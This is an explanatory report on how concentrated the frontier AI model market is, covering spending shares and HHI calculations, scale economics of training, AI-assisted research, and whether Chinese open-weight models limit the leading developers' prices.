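# Concentration among frontier AI developers, and whether Chinese open-weight models counter it

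## Who builds frontier models and how concentrated the market is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models and collect most of what businesses pay to use AI models. Several Chinese companies build models that trail the frontier by some months and publish them for anyone to download. Economists, investors and officials disagree about whether these models keep the market competitive, partly because they measure the market differently.

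The models this report covers are large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Training produces a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's own products or through cloud companies that hold a licence. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, so other people can run the model on their own machines, train it further or sell access to it. Many call these models open-source, though the developers often keep the training data and code private. Fortune (2026) gave the usual reasons a business might want an open-weight model: it costs much less, the business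 can adapt it, and there is less worry that company data will end up training a competitor's product.

### From chips to applications

Most frontier models run on specialised chips called GPUs, and Nvidia held about 90% of the GPU market in 2023. Cloud companies buy the chips for their data centres and rent out the computing power. The three largest had 74% of the world cloud market that year. Both market shares come from the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which also put the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025 and a forecast $660 billion in 2026.

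*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how businesses buy access to trained models. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell such access. A host runs a model on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. Hosts charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. A developer can host its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and can also license cloud companies to host its closed models. Hosting an open-weight model requires no such licence deal, so more than 20 hosts compete to serve some of these models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, most of them serving open-weight models.

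Marketplaces connect the hosts with their customers. The best known is OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through a single API and takes a fee of about 5%. It handles a small share of the world's AI use, but researchers rely heavily on its figures because they are public.

Applications, such as chatbots, coding tools and software for lawyers or doctors, come last in the chain. Independent companies build many of them on other companies' models, but model developers increasingly sell their own applications too. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together bring in $24 billion a year, up from about $1 billion a year earlier, and account for 70% of all spending on AI coding tools (reported in 岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). A few companies span nearly the whole chain. Google, for example,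 designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into products that billions of people already use.

### The developers

OpenAI makes the GPT models and released ChatGPT, still the most popular chatbot, in 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Google makes the Gemini models. Two other American developers, Meta and xAI, account for less of the sales. Meta makes Llama, the most used American open-weight model, and xAI makes Grok.

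The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are a mix of startups and very large consumer companies.

- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, made many people outside China notice Chinese open-weight models for the first time.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen family, which includes many small models. Airbnb relies on Qwen for features that its customers use, according to Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, Menlo Ventures' yearly survey of business spending on AI.
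- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is unusually large for an open-weight model.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. In Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute, GLM-5 appears as a rough match for American models at coding, at a far lower price.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai startup that also makes consumer apps, including Talkie, in which people chat with AI characters.
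- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and publishes open-weight models alongside its main business.
- Xiaomi, best known for phones, does the same.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens in mid-July 2026. The same companies score very low on other measures.

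### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few sellers. Tully and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025, Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined share of 88%.

That sum hides how evenly the three divide the market. A market split 86, 1 and 1 would also score 88%, and it would be a very different place to shop. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding, which gives large firms extra weight. It runs from near zero, with a great many tiny sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared). For Menlo's figures:

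40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and smaller developers held the remaining 12%. That share would add almost nothing to the index if it were split among many tiny firms, and 144 points if one firm held all of it, so the true index lies between 2,770 and 2,914. A market of about 3.6 equal-sized firms would score 2,770.

American antitrust agencies use the same index to screen mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms would exceed that threshold, but a market of six would not. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for presuming a merger illegal at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and Menlo's figures exceed that too. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a lawyers' review of the third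 quarter of 2026, treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

The threshold is used to screen mergers and doesn't apply to a company that gains market share by selling a better model, however large that share becomes. When a merger leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. Combining firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so a merger of OpenAI and Google would have added 1,134 points. Anthropic, at 40%, could not have bought a rival with much more than 1% of the market without triggering the presumption.

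Concentration has since risen. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the next edition of the survey, put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. Earlier estimates, including those in Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), extend the record for these three companies to almost three years.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Combined share | HHI, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
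| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 69% | 2,693 | Tully and colleagues |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% | 2,049 | Menlo Ventures |
| End of 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% | 2,770 | Tully and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% | 4,067 | Menlo Ventures |

The index fell while OpenAI lost its early dominance, then rose steeply as Anthropic pulled ahead. Its latest value is equivalent to a market of about two and a half equal-sized firms.

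These numbers deserve some caution. Menlo discloses that it owns stakes in Anthropic, which ranks first, and in OpenRouter. For the 2025 edition, it surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies about how they divide their AI work among models. It weighted the answers by company size and checked them against public financial figures where it could. This method uses workloads to estimate spending, and the two can differ a lot. Menlo's 2026 edition puts open-weight models at 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending. Some of the jump between the last two rows may reflect a better measure of spending, though the revenue figures leave little doubt that Anthropic grew much faster than its rivals.

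### Which market?

The shares above cover only API spending by US businesses, but people often quote them as if they covered more. The Brookings commentary, for instance, says the three companies controlled almost 90% of a $37 billion market. The $37 billion was Menlo's estimate of all business spending on generative AI, including applications and infrastructure, and API access made up only $12.5 billion of it. A year later, Menlo put the labs' share of this wider total at 69%, up from 50%, and their share of API spending at 95%.

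Anthropic had more total revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, counting every type of customer. Financial Express reported Anthropic's revenue as $16.96 billion, citing the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but two reports put its revenue at $10 billion. *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, in The Information, relied on a person familiar with the matter. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* relied on documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, whose owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI. OpenAI was ahead in the first quarter, with $5.7 billion according to Asianet Newsable, against about $4.7 billion for Anthropic, based on Anthropic's nine-month total of $33.24 billion. Anthropic moved well ahead in the second quarter, with $11.56 billion against the $6.7 billion that Asianet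 Newsable reported for OpenAI.

Among consumers the order reverses. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies close to 1.2 billion weekly users, more than nine in ten of whom pay nothing, so user counts overstate OpenAI's position by revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now supply more than half of the company's revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

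Measured concentration can depend heavily on whether we count spending or tokens, even for the same buyers in the same month. Vercel, which sells tools to web developers, runs a gateway that routes requests to many models. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65.1% of the money spent there and processed 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Its tokens cost about 4.4 times as much, on average, as everyone else's. Anthropic alone would contribute more than 4,200 points to an HHI based on spending, but 900 to one based on tokens. DeepSeek came second by tokens. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens are the better guide to long-run leadership. That measure favours OpenAI, which has cut its prices and is gaining tokens, though Khosla's stake in the company doesn't make the measure wrong. Token counts show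 how much work customers give a model, while spending shows which developers receive money to train the next one.

Concentration can also be measured by counting customers. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reported that 42.4% of the businesses in the spending data of Ramp, a corporate-card company, paid Anthropic in June 2026 and 39.5% paid OpenAI. But a business can pay both companies, and a firm that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $20 million.

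Antitrust economists typically define a market by asking what buyers would switch to if a seller raised its price by a small but noticeable amount, and including those alternatives. If Claude became 10% more expensive, a company that uses it to pull dates and totals out of invoices could probably switch to Qwen or DeepSeek with no loss of quality, so the Chinese models belong in the market for that job. A company that uses Claude to rewrite a large piece of software might find that only two or three models can do it. The market for that job includes only those frontier models, so its HHI is very high regardless of OpenRouter's rankings.

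Frontier models and weaker ones are both widely used. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models near the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play use much weaker ones. Across all uses, at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the best available. A market defined to include only frontier models therefore leaves out most tokens. It probably leaves out a much smaller share of spending, because frontier tokens are much more expensive and businesses spend so much on coding.

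### Few sellers and weak competition

A high HHI means that there are few large sellers, but they may still compete strongly. Two firms that sell near-identical products to customers who can leave at any moment may undercut each other until neither makes much profit. Competition can also be weak among a dozen firms if their customers are all locked into long contracts.

Economists call a market contestable when the threat of new entrants or departing customers restrains sellers, even if there are only a few large ones. In the strict version, which William Baumol and his colleagues developed around 1982, a newcomer can enter, take business from an overpriced incumbent and leave without losing its investment, so the incumbent keeps prices low to deter entry. The OECD applies a looser standard to AI, asking whether customers can switch easily, whether gatekeepers control access to what rivals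 need, and whether the leaders shut competitors out.

By some counts, the market for models has opened up considerably. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and its count of available models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also tracks a price-performance frontier, the set of models that no other model beats at the same price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8, including newcomers from the United States and China. A model typically stays on the frontier for only a few months.

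These counts are a limited measure of competition at the top of the market. A developer can reach the OECD's frontier with a mediocre model if it is cheap enough, so some of the eight firms there may not match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting developers also gives Anthropic the same weight as a startup with no customers, which is how the number of developers could grow fivefold while the three leaders' share of API spending also grew.

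Frequent changes in market leadership are better evidence of competition. OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half to a quarter in under two years. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in 2025, and Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten leading models at the end of that year had existed ten months earlier. (OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more often than most.) The developers' losses also suggest competition, but only weakly, because a company may accept years of losses in the hope of dominating the market later. OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, and Jin reported that it had cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped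 in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, though it made a profit before stock-based pay and a charitable charge.

Most of this is rivalry among companies that were already near the top, and there is less evidence of new entry. A developer can't recover the cost of a training run that produces a second-rate model, so the frontier market isn't contestable in the strict sense, which requires that companies can enter and leave without unrecoverable costs. The leaders can also deny other companies access to their models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and in 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding-tool maker that OpenAI was close to buying. Brookings pointed out that an application maker in that position could switch to another American model or to a Chinese open-weight one.

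A newcomer at the frontier also has to raise an enormous amount of money. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together received more than 60% of all venture capital that went to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

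## The case that frontier AI will stay in a few hands

That entry cost is central to the argument that frontier AI will remain an oligopoly, a market with a handful of sellers, regardless of what anyone releases below the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said companies like Facebook become monopolies through network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to everyone else. He expects AI to look more like cloud computing, where high entry costs leave room for "three, maybe four" companies. He argued that an investor who gives a newcomer $100 billion is also betting that it can learn to do everything the incumbents can. If the bet succeeds, the added competition lowers everyone's profit margins, including the newcomer's.

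Amodei runs one of those three or four companies, and a company that plans to sell shares benefits when investors expect it to have few competitors. But academics have raised similar concerns. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found fierce competition among model developers but doubted it would last. They compared AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years, most gave up, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. Drawing partly on *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (Hagiu and Wright, 2025), the OECD warns in its brief that user data, customer lock-in and AI that improves itself may all add to the advantage of moving first.

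Any of these mechanisms could widen the leaders' lead, or just make it more expensive for every company to keep up. Either effect would keep out newcomers, but only a wider lead would protect the leaders from a well-funded company close behind them.

### Training costs and the number of firms

Korinek and Vipra start with the cost of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This is a fixed cost, so the developer pays the same amount whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and answering each request costs relatively little. The developer's average cost is then:

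average cost per token = training cost ÷ tokens sold + cost of serving one token

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on training a model, then $1 for every million tokens they serve. The larger company sells 10,000 trillion tokens before its model goes out of date, so training adds $1 per million and its average cost is $2. The smaller one sells a tenth as many, so training adds $10 and its average cost is $11. If both charge $5 per million, the larger company makes $30 billion, which it can spend on its next model, and the smaller one loses $6 billion. Because a single model can write code, edit prose and plan holidays, the larger company can also spread its training cost over many industries.

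Amodei uses a model by the 19th-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot to explain how many companies can survive on these terms. In the model, a few firms each decide how much to sell. In the textbook version, with identical products and a straight-line demand curve, if a lone firm would earn a gross profit of *M*, each of *n* firms earns 4*M*/(*n*+1)². If *M* is $160 billion a year, two firms would earn $71 billion each, three $40 billion, four about $26 billion and five about $18 billion. If it costs each firm $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier, four can survive, and a fifth would lose money. If the cost doubles to $40 billion, only three can survive, and they just break even. If the market doubles too, four can survive again.

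So the number of firms depends on whether costs grow faster than the market. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and they left open whether revenue would keep pace. It has lately, with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue rising from about $10 billion to $27 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026. By that reasoning, the market could have supported more frontier firms, but most of the new revenue went to Anthropic.

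Rising costs have already persuaded some companies to drop out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup that had built its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for these deals was that the startups increasingly realised how much it would cost to compete. Brookings pointed out that Apple could have afforded to build a frontier model but chose to use Google's.

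High fixed costs widen the lead, though, only if extra spending produces a noticeably better model. Amodei told Patel that returns to training are logarithmic, which means each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount of capability. A rival that spends half as much as the leader would then stay the same distance behind, whether the budgets are $10 billion and $5 billion or $100 billion and $50 billion. Bigger budgets would make it more expensive to compete without increasing the lead. The lead would grow only if the leader's budget grew by a larger factor each year than its rival's, which could happen if the leader's extra sales paid for its next model. Customers would also have to pay well for the improvement, and rivals would have to lack a cheap way to copy it.

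### The size of the commitments

In 2023 the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited by Korinek and Vipra. AI companies now plan to spend far more. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $895 billion, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Brookings reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was on track to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years. Google's parent, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 alone, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover many years and Alphabet's spending also supports its search engine and cloud customers.

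Amodei used invented numbers to explain why companies that spend like this lose money. A model that cost $1 billion to train might bring in $4 billion the next year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company spends $10 billion that year on the next model, so it loses a lot of money even though each model is profitable. He expects the losses to end when training budgets stop growing so quickly, because a few firms with somewhat different products won't compete their margins down to zero.

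Long contracts can also deter entry. A company that must pay for its data centres whether or not it uses them will accept almost any price that covers its running costs, so potential entrants have to expect low prices. But the same contracts can ruin an incumbent. Developers have to reserve computing power a year or two ahead, and Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion worth for a year in which revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He also said that Anthropic was being more careful than some of its rivals. The commitments therefore entrench a company only if its demand forecasts are roughly right. If one of the three got its forecasts badly wrong, the market would become more concentrated, though perhaps with a different leader.

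### Serving users and learning from them

Large developers may also have lower costs per request. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many customers' requests at once. A rarely used model has too few requests to share each reading, which leaves its chips partly idle. Engineering improvements also save more at scale, because a 10% cut in serving costs saves a hundred times as much for a company with a hundred times the traffic.

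These savings would widen the lead only if they continued at volumes that smaller companies can't reach. The number of hosts has grown rapidly, which suggests that a company doesn't have to be enormous to serve models at a tolerable cost, though some hosts may be losing money. The leaders' margins also leave a lot of room for less efficient competitors. In Amodei's examples, customers pay three or four times what it costs to serve them, so a rival with 20% higher serving costs could still undercut the leader's price.

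User data could matter more. When a programmer accepts, edits or rejects a coding tool's suggestion, the developer learns something about where its model fails. It can use that to train a better model, which attracts more programmers, who supply more data. Amodei described a version of this at Anthropic, whose engineers used Claude Code every day before the public could buy it. That gave the company fast feedback, and millions of outside users now supply more.

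Korinek and Vipra accept that this loop exists but doubt that it is the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind. If the first million corrections improve a model much more than the next million, a smaller company gains more from each new customer than the leader does. Data would widen the lead only if additional data stayed valuable and rivals couldn't get a substitute, for example by paying experts or generating examples with another model.

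OpenAI's history suggests that user data hasn't been decisive so far. ChatGPT has had far more users than any other chatbot since 2022, yet OpenAI lost first place among business customers to Anthropic, which has a much smaller consumer audience. General conversation may be the wrong kind of data for business work, in which case Anthropic's current lead in coding could be more durable than OpenAI's lead in chat was.

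### Ties to chips and clouds

A company is vertically integrated when it owns several stages of production, as Google does. Integration can lower prices, because separate companies at each stage would each add a markup. It also gives the owner ways to hurt competitors. A cloud company that makes its own models could charge rival developers more, or serve them last when chips are scarce. Korinek and Vipra pointed to Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models.

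The OECD expects some of these advantages to grow. Companies that own their infrastructure can cope better with energy shocks and supply shortages. As AI agents gain access to more of a business's computers, customers worried about security may also prefer a bundle from a single large supplier.

Vertical integration gives a company a lasting lead only if it is willing to lose its rivals' business and those rivals have no other suppliers. Suppliers now often gain from helping other developers. Amazon and Alphabet have both invested in Anthropic, for example, so Google's parent profits when Google's competitor does well. Although Google is the most integrated of the three leaders, its share of business API spending more than halved in the first nine months of 2026. Google can still keep developing frontier models for as long as it likes because its other businesses can fund Gemini, but this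 is better evidence for a lasting oligopoly than for a lasting lead by one company.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A compounding advantage would be the most powerful mechanism for concentration. A developer with better models can use them to write code and run experiments, which helps it finish its next model sooner, and that model helps even more. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. In February 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's progress by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why, if that was true, the top companies kept trading places. Amodei replied that 5% had been too little to notice and that the advantage was only starting to build.

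Whether the loop widens the lead depends on who else has it. Epoch AI combines many capability tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. Suppose a follower is 7 points behind, or six months at that pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows to 21 points after a year, and the follower then needs 18 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. If both double their speed, the gap stays at 7 points, but the follower can cover it in three months instead of six.

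The three leaders have published quite different evidence about how large the effect is.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to customers (25%). The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff.

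These numbers show that the agents are useful, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself raised the possibility that researchers had learned to hand over easier tasks. Staff who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own capability index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025. That is slightly above Epoch's 14, but the two indexes use different tests.

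In October, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The laboratory's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% is too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the earlier trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and computing power.

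About six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving its recent gains, as Mathur reported. Google released more models between the two statements, so the effect may have grown. He may also have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements. However, its overall judgement relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff, and a company assessing its own risks has reason to prefer a low estimate. Even if Kavukcuoglu is right, AI-assisted research was helping Google catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is poor evidence that such research helps the leading developer pull away.

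Anthropic offers the best evidence of a large effect. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that figure before publication, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to score, and AI may improve fastest on those tasks.

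Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company removed the evidence because the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If rivals could use such a roadmap, part of Anthropic's lead consists of methods they may discover themselves or learn by hiring its staff. The rest comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. For the loop to keep widening the lead, those models would have to stay well ahead of anything a competitor could build or rent. Amodei admitted to Patel that Anthropic doesn't always manage to stop other AI companies from using its models in their own work.

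Other bottlenecks could slow the loop. As agents take over routine work, the tasks they can't do make up more of what remains, and experiments still need chips. OpenAI named both limits in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If computing power becomes the main constraint, AI-assisted research will favour whoever can afford the most of it, so the argument again rests on fixed costs. However, Amodei also suggested that if AI models could build other AI models without help, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave nobody with a protected position, though he thinks this is a long way off.

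### A lead that keeps changing hands

The main objection is that a market with such strong advantages of scale shouldn't have changed leaders so often. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI then lost the business market to Anthropic, and Google has recently recovered ground in capability. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said users were ready to switch when they saw something that worked better.

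Defenders of the oligopoly view can reply that turnover within a small group doesn't bring in new competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all building large models before the chatbot boom, and their combined share of business API spending kept rising while they traded places. The 16 laboratories had overtaken a model that was 20 months old, which is much easier than matching the current best. Turnover still limits what a leader can charge, because customers can switch to the other two, but it gives a company outside the group little reason to expect that it can catch up.

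xAI is the hardest case for this reply to explain. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months one of its models ranked among the top three on the same leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the frontier. But very few people can spend as much as Musk, and competing there has become more expensive since then. A strong model also wasn't enough to win xAI many business customers. In September 2026, all the developers outside the top three, including xAI, shared about 5% of business API spending.

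## The case that open-weight models restore competition

Supporters of open-weight models think a company can limit the leaders' prices without matching their models, as long as it gives customers a good enough alternative. Those who predict a lasting oligopoly count only frontier developers as competitors. If the supporters are right, the market could be contestable even with only two or three frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, made the fullest case for this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two could, such as rail service between two small towns. They argue that AI isn't one, mainly because other companies can follow the leaders cheaply.

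### How a free model limits the price of a better one

Any host with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model without a deal with its developer, and customers have little reason to pay one host more than another for identical answers. Hosts undercut each other, so the price nears an efficient host's cost of running the model. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) makes this point about R1, whose price depended on the cost of renting chips and not on a single vendor's decision. Hosts other than the developer also have no training costs to recover. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for a later model, V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to the Hindustan Times.

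Customers of closed models can now fall back on open-weight ones. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe this option as a ceiling on what frontier developers can charge. A company might pay a great deal to avoid losing AI altogether, but it won't pay one developer that much when another model is nearly as good and costs much less.

Suppose a company uses AI to fix software bugs, and each fix saves $20 of an engineer's time. A closed model succeeds on 80% of attempts, so an attempt is worth $16 on average. With no alternative, the company would pay up to $16. Now a host offers an open model that succeeds 70% of the time and costs $1 per attempt. Using it leaves the company $13 better off ($14 minus $1). The closed model has to leave the company at least as well off, so its seller can charge no more than $3. In general:

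highest closed price = open price + value of a success × (closed success rate − open success rate)

The table uses invented success rates to show how this price falls as the lag shrinks. In the last column, the company also spends $10 cleaning up each failure, so each attempt has $30 at stake instead of $20.

| Open model's lag | Open model's success rate | Highest closed price | Highest closed price if failures cost $10 |
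|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | – | $16 | $14 |
| 12 months | 50% | $7 | $10 |
| 8 months | 60% | $5 | $7 |
| 4 months | 70% | $3 | $4 |
| None | 80% | $1 | $1 |

If the closed model costs $2 per attempt to run, a four-month lag leaves its seller with at most $1 per attempt for training if failures are harmless, and at most $2 if they are expensive. With no lag, the seller can't cover its running costs.

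The lag matters more here than the price of the open model. If hosts cut that price from $1 to 10 cents, the most a closed seller can charge falls by only 90 cents. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a possibility harsher for closed sellers, in which their models always cost seven times as much as mass-market ones. A tenfold fall in open prices would then cut closed prices tenfold too. This doesn't follow from the fallback argument unless the open models also improve.

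The company's best fallback may also be another closed model. If OpenAI offers an equally good model for $2.50, Anthropic has to match that price whether or not an open model exists. The open model matters more if the leaders stop competing hard with each other. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that if the leaders tacitly agreed to raise prices, many customers could move to less capable models.

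### Why it costs less to follow

The fallback is useful only if someone can afford to keep it up to date. Goldstein and Salib think many companies can, because capability rises slowly with spending and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

Researchers describe the slow rise with a power law. The part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove, called the reducible error, is proportional to C^−α, where C is the amount of computing used in training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) takes α to be 0.155. At that value, halving the reducible error requires almost 90 times as much computing, and a rival that uses half as much computing as the leader has a reducible error only 11% higher.

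Costs also fall because researchers find better training methods. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that these methods halve the cost of training a model to a given level of performance every eight months. They argue that railways would have been a less troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the 19th century. At that rate, a competitor could have built the same line four years later for one sixty-fourth of the original cost.

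Goldstein and Salib's main example is GPT-4, which cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research that came before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves it out too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. Still, if training costs halved every eight months, GPT-4's would only have fallen to about $16 million by then. Cheaper chips and DeepSeek's own engineering may explain the rest of the drop, if DeepSeek's accounts are accurate.

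A follower's costs rise steeply the closer it stays to the leader. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year the leaders use five times as much computing and better methods make each unit 2.8 times as effective, so effective computing grows 14-fold. Matching the leader's model from a year ago would then take a fourteenth of the leader's current training budget, or 7%. Staying six months behind would take 27%, and four months would take 41%. The open models that most limit the prices of closed models are therefore also the most expensive to train.

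Followers can save more by starting from another developer's open model. They can improve it through reinforcement learning, which trains it on problems by rewarding successful attempts, or through distillation, which trains it on a stronger model's outputs. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, roughly 40 times as much as reproducing the previous frontier in these ways. He forecasts that the ratio will reach the thousands by 2030, but this depends on his assumptions about chip prices and efficiency.

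Goldstein and Salib also think that training costs are modest compared with the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. But a company must also pay for the next model to stay at the frontier, and the leading developers have since committed to spending far more. Their reply to the worry about user data is stronger. They argue that reinforcement learning depends mainly on good practice problems, which engineers can build without millions of users.

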